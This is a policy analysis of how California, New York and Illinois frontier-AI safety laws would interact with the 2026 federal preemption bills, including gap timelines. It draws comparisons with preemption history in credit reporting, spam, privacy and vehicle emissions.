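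Expertise is a good argument for federal testing. Expert testers may find a dangerous ability that a company missed, whereas a published framework describes what the company intends to do. For finding such abilities, federal testing could be more useful than anything in SB 53.

An agreement to be tested is not equivalent to an enforceable duty, because a company may be free to leave a voluntary agreement, and the agreement may not oblige it to act on what the testers find. Testing before release also does little to help the authorities learn of an accident six months later. Under the proposal as written, a company would have counted as complying with state law just by entering the agreement, whereas under the statutes a developer has to keep meeting the federal standard and can face a penalty if it fails.

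The EU code is a stronger candidate for equivalence than a testing agreement because binding European law backs it. But California would have relied on European officials to enforce the rules and receive the reports. California could reasonably accept the same documents from a company without accepting the company's signature of the code as proof of compliance.

The law that Newsom signed seven weeks after the letter comes close to that position. It recognises only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, and only for incident reporting. But developers must explain how their frameworks incorporate international standards, and they may publish their transparency reports as part of a larger document, so a company can reuse much of its European paperwork. It is still accountable to California for its conduct.

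By July 2026 OpenAI was making a different argument, which Lehane (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this approach, states pass laws that mirror one another, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress can then adopt the shared approach more easily. The shared elements are published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. OpenAI still wanted the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced models, but it now also wanted "clear requirements" for companies, including whistleblower protections.

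That is a considerable shift from the 2025 letter, which proposed that a federal agreement replace state duties. The later article also gives a reason to doubt that proposal. Lehane acknowledges that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework, and warns against relying on "an undefined federal process". If companies did not yet know what federal testing would involve, a state had little basis for finding it equivalent to its own law.

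There is some evidence that reverse federalism is working. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, since the companies concerned operate in all of them. The standard has so far become stricter as the states have copied one another. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits, which OpenAI now counts among the essential elements.

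They are less certain to keep raising it. Lehane warns against "policy creep" and says states should stay out of highly technical reviews and major national security risks. If legislators took this advice, the next state would copy the existing template and add little. That would suit a company that already complies with the template, and might also produce clearer rules. But the template dates from 2025, and a state that found a serious omission would have to depart from the template to fix it.

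Supporters of the state laws disagree about what the laws should lead to. OpenAI presents them as steps towards a federal framework, which it considers essential. Capitol News Illinois reported Governor Pritzker's signing of SB 315 as part of a push for a state-driven national framework "in lieu of federal regulations". The equivalence clauses can serve either aim for now, because developers must follow the state rules until a federal standard qualifies. If Congress did pass a law, three state agencies would still have to decide separately whether it qualifies, so California could accept a company's federal reports while Illinois rejected them.

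## What the federal bills of 2025 and 2026 would do to state AI laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state rules on frontier AI. But two House texts are detailed enough to work out when each state duty would end and when a federal duty would replace it.

### From a moratorium to draft bills

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025 contained no federal safety rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal for a single national framework. The state laws stayed in force because a president cannot repeal a state statute by instructing federal officials.

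Executive Order 14409 followed on June 2, 2026. It created a voluntary framework for frontier developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The order would probably not affect any of the state clauses, because it is neither a law nor a regulation, and a voluntary framework for assessments is not a standard for reporting incidents.

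Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. That requirement is binding, but a letter to one company is probably not a regulation, and an export licence has little in common with a published safety protocol.

The first detailed House text, a discussion draft, has the same date as the June order. A formal bill followed in July, reports of a Senate draft appeared in September, and revisions to the House bill came in November.

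### The June draft: three years without state rules on development

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under Section 121, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The words "continue in effect" mean the ban would cover existing laws, and "any" means it would cover models far less capable than frontier ones.

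The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens on or after deployment. They would also keep their general laws and the remedies that courts have developed for wrongful harm.

This division would preempt some parts of the state acts and leave others in force. A safety framework mostly describes how a developer tests and protects a model before release, so the duty to publish one would probably be preempted. A duty to report an accident involving a model already in public use would probably survive. Transparency reports could be treated either way, because developers publish them at deployment but fill them with the results of earlier tests. Summaries of the risks from internal use are even harder to classify, since Section 121 treats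 a model as deployed once it is "available for use" and doesn't specify by whom. Roll Call reported that the draft would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but on this reading some of their reporting duties might survive.

The draft would also displace state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. A question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists two from California. AB 2013 makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data. SB 942, which the draft would preempt in part, makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate.

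A federal standards agency would write voluntary standards to replace the watermarking rule. On training data, the office explains that the draft would concentrate reporting on frontier developers and spare start-ups and open-source projects, but the draft's list of what frontier developers must publish does not include training data. The draft would therefore preempt state rules on both subjects without putting binding federal rules in their place, though it contains substantial federal duties elsewhere.

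Those duties go further than the three state acts, none of which requires an outside judgement on whether the safeguards are adequate. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" twice a year to check whether they had followed their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough.

Section 121 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The sections on transparency and verification, and the section establishing the federal centre that runs them, would expire on the same day. Under the old bankruptcy cases on suspended state laws, the state duties would probably take effect again when the federal ones ended.

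But each section has its own expiry clause, so Congress could renew the bar on state law and let the federal duties lapse. It could also make the bar permanent, as it did with an earlier temporary preemption in credit reporting.

### The FRONTIER Act and the word "new"

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version as H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bar on state requirements in Section 9 is narrower than the June draft's and has no expiry date. No state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports to government.

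The bill does not define "new", and whether existing state laws survive depends on that definition. If "new" means imposed after the federal law passes, California's act would survive, but states could not add to their existing rules. Illinois would be a difficult case because its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, and a developer could argue that they are new when they take effect.

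"New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. On that reading, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports because the bill sets the same deadline. But a state could not demand a disclosure that federal law does not require.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office evidently intended a wider effect. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as aimed at closely related state statutes and gives the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples. The word "enforce" also suggests this, since a state that could not adopt a law would rarely have one to enforce. A court would therefore probably hold that the clause preempts existing duties. But the summary is not part of the statute, and a state attorney general could reasonably argue that Congress wrote "new" for a reason. Replacing "new" with a date would settle the question.

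The bar also covers many more companies than the federal duties do. It applies to anyone who builds an AI model, whereas the duty to publish a framework applies only to "large frontier developers". To count as one, a company must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. California's test is revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

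A frontier developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years must publish a framework under California law. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, and if it preempted California's existing duties, California could no longer require one either. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

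Some state rules would remain. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections fall outside the three subjects, which matters because the FRONTIER Act drops the whistleblower section of the June draft. A state might also be able to require developers to build in a way to shut a model down, because such a rule does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reporting. It could not make them publish a plan for the shutdown, however. A developer would probably argue that the shutdown rule obstructed the federal scheme, and a court would have to decide whether the rule was impliedly preempted.

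### How long the gaps would last

Neither text delays the bar on state law, so it would take effect on enactment, while most of the federal duties would start later. The table is based on three assumptions: enactment is on March 1, 2027, officials use all the time allowed but miss no deadlines, and the bar applies to the state duty in each row.

| Duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
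| Report on each new model at release | Starts at once; no gap | Starts at once; no gap |
| Incident reports to government | August 28, 2027; gap of 180 days | August 28, 2027; gap of 180 days |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No federal duty; gap has no end date during the bar | Reporting channel opens by August 28, 2027; gap of at least 180 days |
| Published safety framework | March 1, 2028; gap of one year | March 1, 2028; gap of one year |
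| Audit of compliance with the framework | March 1, 2028; gap of two months in Illinois | March 1, 2028; gap of two months in Illinois |
| End of the bar on state law | March 1, 2030 | None |

The audit gap is short because Illinois's audit duty would not have started until January 2028. The state's framework gap would be equally short. In California and New York, framework duties would already be in force by March 2027, so the framework gap would last the full year.

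During that year, most large developers would probably leave their frameworks online. Several published one before any state required it. But a company could weaken its framework, or stop following it, without breaking a frontier AI statute.

The incident-reporting gap is shorter but may be more dangerous. Both texts require developers to report incidents through a federal channel, which officials have 180 days to set up. Until it opens, a developer that lost control of a model would have no federal channel to report it through. From enactment, however, developers would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about any incident that threatened imminent death or serious injury.

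The FRONTIER Act would also immediately empower the Secretary of Commerce to order a developer to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. This power would be hard to use well in the first months, because the Secretary would not yet be receiving the reports most likely to reveal such a risk.

Officials could also miss their deadlines, and neither bill would then restore state law. The June draft gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the federal centre and three more months to appoint its director. That could leave the director about a month to open the incident channel. Developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year, but the draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules.

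The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for those rules but no deadline for issuing the first licence. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier one year after the first licensed organisation had the capacity to do the work, so this duty has no fixed start date. The delay would postpone what is probably the bill's greatest improvement on state law, but it is not strictly a coverage gap, because no state act requires the same assessment.

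State attorneys general could also face a gap in enforcement. Both texts would let them opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under federal law, but only under regulations, and neither text sets a deadline for those. Meanwhile, they could not enforce the state duties covered by the bar. Neither text protects pending cases, so a developer accused of breaking a state reporting rule in January 2027 might argue that the state had to drop the case in March.

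### The November revisions and the next Congress

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full bill text to follow, according to her news release on Targeted News Service. The revisions would keep stronger state standards, so the bill would now set a minimum standard instead of a maximum. An outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, appeared the same day. The length of any gap will depend on the final wording of these bills.

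The updated FRONTIER Act could leave a gap in incident reporting, depending on when it preempts weaker state rules. If the bill keeps its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, New York's rule, which has the same deadline, would presumably stay, but California's weaker 15-day rule could be preempted. If that happened on enactment, California would have no reporting rule until the federal reporting channel opened, even though Congress had meant to raise the standard. A federal minimum standard avoids this gap only if the weaker state rule stays in force until the federal duty begins.

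LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the July bill's referral on July 23 and lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Party control changes at the same time. Republicans have held both chambers since January 2025, so the change helps Trahan's party and probably improves the chances of a federal floor. But President Trump could still veto a bill, and his December 2025 order favoured a single national framework, which may be hard to reconcile with a law that leaves states free to go further.

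### The state clauses under each federal text

SB 3444 never became law, but another state could copy its sunset clause. The table shows how each federal text would affect a statute with that clause and the three acts with equivalence clauses. It assumes the most likely reading of SB 3444's wording, which is that the state act ends permanently when the federal law is enacted.

| Federal text | Statute with SB 3444's clause | California, New York and Illinois acts |
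|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | No trigger, because there are no federal requirements to overlap with. State AI rules stop for ten years and then return. | State AI rules stop for ten years and then return. The agencies have no federal standard to designate. |
| June 2026 draft | The whole act ends on enactment. Nothing revives when the federal bar expires. | Duties about development stop and return after three years. Reporting duties for deployed models probably stay. |
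| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The whole act ends on enactment. Nothing revives if Congress later repeals the federal law. | Disclosure, audit and incident duties probably stop and return only if Congress lifts the bar. Whistleblower protections stay in California and Illinois. |
| November 2026 revisions | The whole act ends on enactment, including any duties stricter than the federal ones. Nothing revives. | Stricter duties stay. Weaker ones yield and return if Congress repeals the federal law. |

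The bottom row shows the biggest problem for anyone thinking of copying the clause, because a federal minimum meant to preserve stricter state rules would end them. Trahan's revisions could prevent this only if Congress wrote its law to avoid triggering such clauses, and even then a court would have to apply the state's wording.

The longest gap would come from combining the June draft with SB 3444's clause. The state act would end in March 2027, the federal framework duty would start by March 2028, and both the federal duties and the bar on state law would expire in March 2030. The state could then regulate but would have no statute in force. In California, New York and Illinois, the suspended duties would resume automatically.

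The equivalence clauses would have different effects under each bill. If the June draft left some state incident-reporting duties in force, California might accept the federal rule, which has the same 15-day deadline as its own. New York and Illinois would probably reject it because they allow only 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule could meet the deadline in all three states, but Section 9 would probably bar the state duty it was meant to satisfy, leaving the clauses with no purpose. Under the November revisions, the stricter state duties would remain, so the clauses could work as their drafters intended.

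### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and sells access to it across the country. If Illinois changes how the company must test that model, customers in Texas get the Illinois version too, although they had no vote in Illinois. The June draft makes a related argument in its findings, that AI development is a matter of national economic significance and needs uniform federal oversight. This is a good argument for federal rules on development but a weaker one against state incident reports, since sending California an extra report does not change the model that anyone else uses.

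Supporters also cite the cost of complying with many laws. In a statement released by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty states. According to the same release, the spending thresholds spare smaller companies needless paperwork. So far, three states have passed frontier AI acts, and the acts are similar. The concern about a patchwork is more persuasive as a prediction, because the other forty-seven legislatures could still write something different.

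Federal bodies are also better placed than states to test for dangerous abilities, as OpenAI argued to California, and they could license verifiers once for the whole country. These are strong reasons to pass a federal law, but Congress could give them both powers without displacing any state duties. Preemption may be needed to get the votes, which is a political reason to include it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argued that the preemption in the June draft outweighed the draft's benefits. The draft's scope and timing give his judgement considerable support. States would have lost power over the development of every AI model for three years, but the main federal duties would have been guaranteed for at most two of those years. Some of the displaced state laws would have had no binding federal replacement.

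The best defence of the draft is that its verification scheme was worth more than the state duties it displaced. An outside expert who can declare a company's safeguards inadequate may prevent harm that a published framework would only describe. Anyone who expects the federal centre to license good verifiers on time could reasonably accept three years without state rules. But the draft set no deadline for the licensing rules, and the verification section would have expired after those three years, so the scheme's value depended heavily on officials working quickly.

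Others disliked the draft for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The July bill addressed part of this criticism. It narrowed the bar from all development to three subjects, shortened the incident deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and added the power to suspend a model. In a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Bullock praised the bill but listed flaws he wanted fixed, and Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy welcomed a revision with "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to have been less enthusiastic, judging by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on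 Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Parshall is right about the reporting deadline, but the July text did not shorten the year between the bar on state law and the federal framework duty. It also removed the June text's three-year limit on preemption, so a state that regretted the bargain would have to persuade Congress to change the law instead of waiting for preemption to expire.

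Permanence would matter less if the federal standard kept improving. The July standard is respectable on paper. It counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which California does not, and it requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. A future Under Secretary could strengthen or weaken those requirements without returning to Congress, and states could not require anything stricter on the three subjects.

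## Privacy: credit reports, spam and exemptions for regulated firms

Congress made preemption in credit reporting temporary at first, then permanent, so preemption under the June 2026 AI draft could also outlast its three-year limit. Congress also displaced a strict state spam law two weeks before it was due to take effect. In other privacy laws, states themselves exempted firms that federal law already covered.

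### Credit reporting: an eight-year trial

Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs this business, at first displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with it. In 1996 Congress added ceiling preemption on seven subjects, including the contents of credit reports, the time a bureau has to deal with a disputed entry, the duties of lenders that supply data, and the sharing of customer data among affiliates (companies under common ownership).

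Congress meant the ceiling as a trial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's notice *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) quotes the 1994 debates. Senator Richard Bryan, a sponsor, recalled that businesses had wanted preemption "while a new Federal law demonstrated its effectiveness". Representative Joseph Kennedy expected the states to step in again if the federal law was failing consumers after eight years.

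The expiry was narrower than those speeches suggest. The bar would end only for state laws that were passed after January 1, 2004, expressly supplemented the federal act and gave consumers greater protection. Older state laws would not have taken effect again automatically, so each legislature would have had to vote again.

California consumer groups prepared to use the opening with a ballot initiative planned for March 2004, which would have required a customer's consent before affiliates shared data for secondary purposes. After they began collecting signatures, the legislature passed a compromise bill that banks had fought, by 78 to 1 and 33 to 6, according to Consumer Watchdog. Under a literal reading of the exception, this law would not have qualified, because California enacted it in August 2003.

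The credit industry lobbied hard to keep the bar. Roll Call's *Credit Card Industry Steps Up Lobbying* (2003) describes a new coalition that included Citigroup, Capital One, MasterCard and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Citigroup spent about $1,500 per person to take congressional staff to a three-day conference in Nevada. CU Times' *California Senators to Offer Affiliate Sharing Opt-Out Amendment* (2003) reports that about 25 trade groups then wrote to Senate leaders, citing a study that predicted gross domestic product would fall 2% and 3.5 million jobs would be lost if the bar lapsed.

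That forecast is hard to believe, since the lapse alone would not have changed any rules. A Federal Reserve official made the more modest argument to the Senate that state limits on the contents of reports could make credit harder to get and more expensive. The House voted 392 to 30 to keep preemption, and President Bush signed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act on December 4, 2003, four weeks before the deadline.

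### What consumers gained in exchange

The deadline also gave consumer groups some bargaining power. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, would add preemption to the bill only in return for more consumer protections, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Shelby Dangles Preemption for Tougher Privacy Rules in FCRA* (2003).

*After the FACT Act* (Hillebrand, 2013), an analysis for the publisher of Consumer Reports, calls the permanent bar the act's biggest loss for consumers. But consumers also gained considerably. The act entitled everyone to a free credit report each year. People who feared identity theft could put a fraud alert on their file, which required lenders to take extra steps before granting credit. Victims could demand records of what a thief had bought in their name, and home-loan applicants could see their credit scores for free.

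Seven states already required free annual credit reports, so the federal act extended that right to people in the other 43. *Recommendations to Improve the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Mierzwinski, 2003), testimony for eleven consumer and privacy organisations, observed that nearly every reform in the House bill followed earlier state action. This is good evidence that a federal bargain can spread state protections nationwide.

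Congress also exempted some state laws from preemption by name. The seven states kept their own rules on how often bureaus must provide free reports, and California and Colorado kept their laws on disclosing credit scores. The 1996 amendments had already exempted some laws in force on September 30 of that year. Such exceptions preserve existing state laws but don't allow other states to adopt similar ones.

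The bargain left out one of California's main demands. The state's two senators wanted customers to be able to stop many affiliates from sharing their data, but the final act only let customers refuse marketing based on that data. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the permanent bar displaced part of California's own limits on affiliate sharing. Since the federal rule was weaker and the state could not exceed it, this part of the episode meets the test for baseline lock-in.

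Mierzwinski had warned that without another expiry date, Congress would probably never overcome its inertia and review the act. He was partly wrong. Most of the 2003 bars on state identity theft rules covered only the specific conduct that federal law required, so states were able to pass security freeze laws. A freeze stops new lenders from seeing a person's file, which makes it harder for a thief to open an account in that person's name. In 2018 Congress made freezes free nationwide and barred further state rules on them.

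The federal standard therefore improved in an area where states had stayed free to experiment. State experiments may not fully explain the improvement, because a huge data breach at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 also helped. Still, the state freeze laws gave Congress a tested remedy to adopt. States could not have supplied one on a subject closed to them since 1996.

### The gap that regulators avoided

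The 2003 act nearly caused a coverage gap as well. Congress had let the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, set many of its starting dates. The agencies made the preemption provisions effective on December 31, 2003. The Federal Reserve (2003) explained that they were acting without advance public comment because the old bar on state laws would expire the next day. But the new federal protections would start between six months and three years after enactment.

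On December 19 three consumer groups wrote to the agencies because they feared that state identity theft laws would end before federal ones began. Mierzwinski had given the Senate the example of California, which was about to require shops to shorten the card numbers printed on receipts, while the House bill would not require this until 2007.

Four days later, staff at the Federal Reserve Board and Federal Trade Commission (2003) replied that each state rule would continue until the matching federal duty began. They pointed to the wording of the new bar, which displaced state rules only "with respect to the conduct required by the specific provisions" of federal law, and a federal provision that has not taken effect requires no conduct.

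Bank of America, Visa, Wells Fargo and others wanted immediate preemption, arguing that following state rules for a short time and then switching would be costly and confusing. State attorneys general, consumer groups and three members of Congress wanted each bar on state rules to take effect only when the matching federal duty did. The Federal Reserve Board and Federal Trade Commission kept to the staff's reading in *Effective Dates for the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2004), but did not rule on any particular state law.

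The wording of the bar, as the agencies read it, prevented gaps of up to three years. The AI bills of June and July 2026 have no comparable wording. Adding such wording would close most of the gaps those bills would leave, but would also create some duplicated or short-lived compliance work.

### How courts read the bar now

About 15 million people have medical debt on their credit reports, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), which represents low-income consumers. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia restrict the reporting of such debt. Their power to do so depends on a 1996 phrase that bars state rules on "any subject matter regulated under" the federal section on the contents of reports. That section mainly limits how long old debts can stay on a report. The phrase could bar all state rules on the contents of reports, or only rules on the particular matters that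 the section covers.

In 2022 the consumer bureau read the bar on state rules narrowly and told states that they could restrict medical debt on credit reports. In October 2025, under a new administration, it called that view "manifestly wrong" and concluded that Congress had barred state rules across the whole field of credit reporting. It argued that state limits would make it harder for lenders to identify risky borrowers, so safer borrowers would pay more. The National Consumer Law Center replies that medical debts have little or no value in predicting whether someone will repay a loan. The bureau acknowledges that its 2025 interpretation has no legal force.

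Three federal appeals courts have read the bar narrowly, and in 2022 one of them rejected the industry's broad reading and upheld Maine's limits on reporting medical debt. But on August 10, 2026, in *Consumer Data Industry Association v. State of Texas*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked a 2019 state law that kept certain surprise medical bills off credit reports. The judge rejected the industry's widest reading, but he reasoned that federal law limits the reporting of "adverse" information and that medical debt is adverse.

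He relied heavily on the history of the expiry date. Congress had planned to let states give consumers greater protection from 2004, but repealed the expiry date before they could. The judge treated this as "strong evidence" that Congress meant to block such laws. Repealing an expiry date can therefore remove states' chance to legislate and also help persuade a court that the remaining bar is broad. The same could happen if Congress passed an AI law with a three-year bar and later made it permanent.

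As a second reason, the judge held that medical debt in general was a federally regulated subject because federal law restricts the reporting of veterans' medical debt. On this reasoning, a federal protection for one group stops a state from giving the same protection to everyone else.

Texas now has neither the state rule nor the federal one, because another federal court in the state struck down the consumer bureau's medical debt rule in July 2025. The three big credit bureaus have provided some relief by voluntarily dropping paid medical debts, debts under $500 and debts less than a year overdue. In many of the states with restrictions, little or no medical debt appears on reports. Lock-in is real in Texas but uncertain elsewhere, with suits pending in Maine and Colorado. The Texas case took seven years to reach judgment, and the phrase at issue is thirty years old.

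### Spam: a strict state law that never took effect

In 2003 California passed SB 186, which would have banned unsolicited commercial email to or from a California address starting January 1, 2004. Senders would have needed the recipient's direct consent or an existing business relationship. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message.

Marketers urged Congress to act before that date, according to *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1* (Archie, 2003). President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and it took effect on January 1, the day SB 186 would have. The act let companies email anyone who had not opted out. State attorneys general had opposed the bill, saying it was full of loopholes.

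The federal spam act left no period without rules, but it caused a lasting loss of enforcement because ordinary recipients cannot sue under it. Only federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can. Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Antispam Law* (2004), a law firm's alert, counted more than 35 states with spam laws and expected the act to displace many of their private rights to sue. People in the remaining states, fourteen at most, gained a right to opt out that their states had not given them.

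Congress let states keep their general laws on trespass, contract, fraud and computer crime, and their rules against "falsity or deception" in commercial email. Courts have disagreed about how broadly to read the exception for falsity or deception. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that Oklahoma could not penalise immaterial errors in the sender details of cruise advertisements. In 2009 another limited the exception to conduct resembling traditional fraud or deceit, and rejected a Washington man's claims about sender names that did not clearly identify the company. A California appeals court read the exception more broadly in 2011, allowing claims without proof that anyone had relied on the falsehood.

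States still use the powers over spam that federal law left them. In April 2025 Washington's supreme court read the state's spam law as forbidding any false or misleading subject line, such as a false claim that a sale was about to end. But no state can require senders to get consent before emailing a first honest advertisement.

The federal standard has changed little in almost 23 years, and it still relies on people opting out instead of opting in. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission advised against a national do-not-email list, partly because spammers could use it to find working addresses. In 2008 it barred companies from charging people to opt out or making them go through several web pages to do so. It reviewed the rules again in 2019 and left them unchanged.

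Spam is a clearer case of lock-in than credit reporting. The surviving federal rule is weaker on consent and private enforcement, and states may not exceed it. Canada has required consent since 2014, so a stricter rule is at least workable. It is much less certain that SB 186 would have reduced spam, because the worst senders hide their identities and operate abroad. Email filters have probably done more for most people than either law could. The episode is good evidence that a weak standard can last, but it is hard to judge from it how much harm the standard did.

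### State laws that exempt regulated firms

Congress displaced the state rules in both cases. Many state privacy laws themselves exempt firms or data covered by federal privacy law, even where federal law would let the state go further.

The main federal law on financial privacy is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It requires financial firms to explain how they use customers' data and to let customers refuse some sharing with outside companies. States can give greater protection. In a November 2024 report, *State Consumer Privacy Laws and the Monetization of Consumer Financial Data*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined the eighteen general privacy laws that states had passed since 2018. All of them exempted financial institutions, financial data already covered by federal law, or both.

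State privacy laws typically let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and stop its sale. Gramm-Leach-Bliley gives no general right to correct or delete data. A customer may therefore have the right to make a shop delete their purchase history, but not to make the bank that processed the payments delete its records. The bureau urged states to consider whether their exemptions left people without protection.

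Exempting a whole firm from a state privacy law excludes more data than exempting only particular kinds of data. For example, a car dealer that arranges loans counts as a financial institution under federal law. If a state exempts the entire firm, the dealer's records of people who browsed its website but never asked for a loan may fall outside both state and federal law. Federal law does not cover these records because they don't involve a financial product, and state law does not cover them because the state exempts the dealer.

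Two states have narrowed their exemptions. Montana ended its blanket exemption for financial institutions in October 2025, a year after its privacy law took effect. Connecticut did the same in July 2026, three years after its law took effect. Both still exempt banks, credit unions, insurers and data covered by Gramm-Leach-Bliley, so the change mostly affects other companies, such as non-bank lenders. Federal and state examiners inspect banks regularly, which is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. But examiners check compliance with the laws that apply to the bank, and those laws may not require it to delete anything.

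These exemptions are the closest privacy parallel to the clause in SB 3444. Both apply when federal law covers a firm or subject, even if it gives less protection than the state law. However, an exempted firm never had the state duty, whereas a sunset clause ends a duty that people may already rely on. The exemptions still show that a gap in protection can last a long time, since it continues until the legislature votes again and most of the eighteen states have not narrowed their exemptions.

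### Health privacy: a federal minimum

Federal health privacy law leaves states more room to regulate. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. It overrides a contrary state privacy rule only if the state rule is less protective. California, for example, lets patients sue over some leaks of their medical records, although HIPAA gives them no such right.

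HIPAA also shows how state law can protect people during a long federal delay. In 1996 Congress gave itself three years to pass detailed health privacy legislation, and it missed the deadline. The health department then issued a privacy rule in December 2000, which required most organisations to comply from April 2003. State medical privacy laws stayed in force for those six and a half years. A clause that ended them when Congress passed HIPAA would have left patients without comparable federal protection until 2003.

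HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy rules in force, so a hospital chain working in several states has to compare each state's rules with HIPAA, provision by provision, to find the stricter one. But many general state privacy laws exempt HIPAA data or whole HIPAA-regulated organisations, just as they do for finance, so a hospital's website data may not be covered by a state law that federal law would have allowed to apply.

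As of 2026, Congress has not passed a general privacy law. A 2022 bill cleared its House committee by 53 votes to 2, and a 2024 draft was led by members of both parties, but both lapsed. Each would have displaced most general state privacy laws, and California's opposition to this helped stop the 2022 bill.

A new federal bill could extend privacy rights to people in states without a privacy law, much as the 2003 act extended free credit reports to people who lacked them. Congress could do this without overriding stronger state laws, as it did in HIPAA, but industry would probably be less supportive. No expiry date is forcing Congress to decide this time, and state privacy laws remain in force while it debates.

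## Vehicle emissions: what happened when California accepted the federal standard

For model years 2012 to 2025, California let carmakers meet its greenhouse gas standards by meeting the federal ones. When the federal government moved to weaken its standards in 2018, California amended its rule within weeks so that the weaker version would not count. It could fall back on its own standards because it had never repealed them. They remain in its regulations in 2026, although the federal standards no longer exist.

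### One state with its own standards

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles but made an exception for California, as the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains. California had begun controlling vehicle pollution statewide ten years earlier, and carmakers feared a different rule in every state.

California needs a waiver of preemption from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to enforce its own vehicle emissions standards. The state must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. EPA can refuse only if it finds that this determination is arbitrary, that California does not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the Clean Air Act's section on federal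 vehicle standards. EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one request in full, according to a September 2026 opinion by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025 seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. The states that follow California account for about 40% of new car and light truck registrations.

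States may choose a stricter rule than the federal one, but only if California has written it, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

### Seven years from state law to enforceable standard

In 2002 California passed a law requiring its Air Resources Board (CARB) to limit greenhouse gases from cars. CARB approved standards in 2004 that would start with model year 2009, and in 2005 it asked EPA for a waiver. EPA published its refusal in March 2008. It reasoned that climate change was a global problem, so California's own conditions were not "compelling and extraordinary".

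The agency reversed itself under President Obama and granted the waiver in July 2009. It found that opponents had not disproved the evidence that California faced particular harm, including worse ozone pollution, wildfires and reduced water supplies from melting snow.

The state had therefore waited seven years to enforce its law. During that time, carmakers faced neither a state nor a federal greenhouse gas standard for cars. The effect on them was the same as a coverage gap, though strictly it was not one, because no state duty had yet begun.

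The waiver was part of a wider settlement that Obama had announced in May 2009. EPA would set the first federal greenhouse gas standards for cars, covering model years 2012 to 2016, carmakers would drop their lawsuits, and California would accept compliance with the federal programme. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 1961.1*, a manufacturer "may elect to demonstrate compliance" in this way. People in the industry call this a "deemed to comply" provision, and it works much like the equivalence clauses in the three state AI acts.

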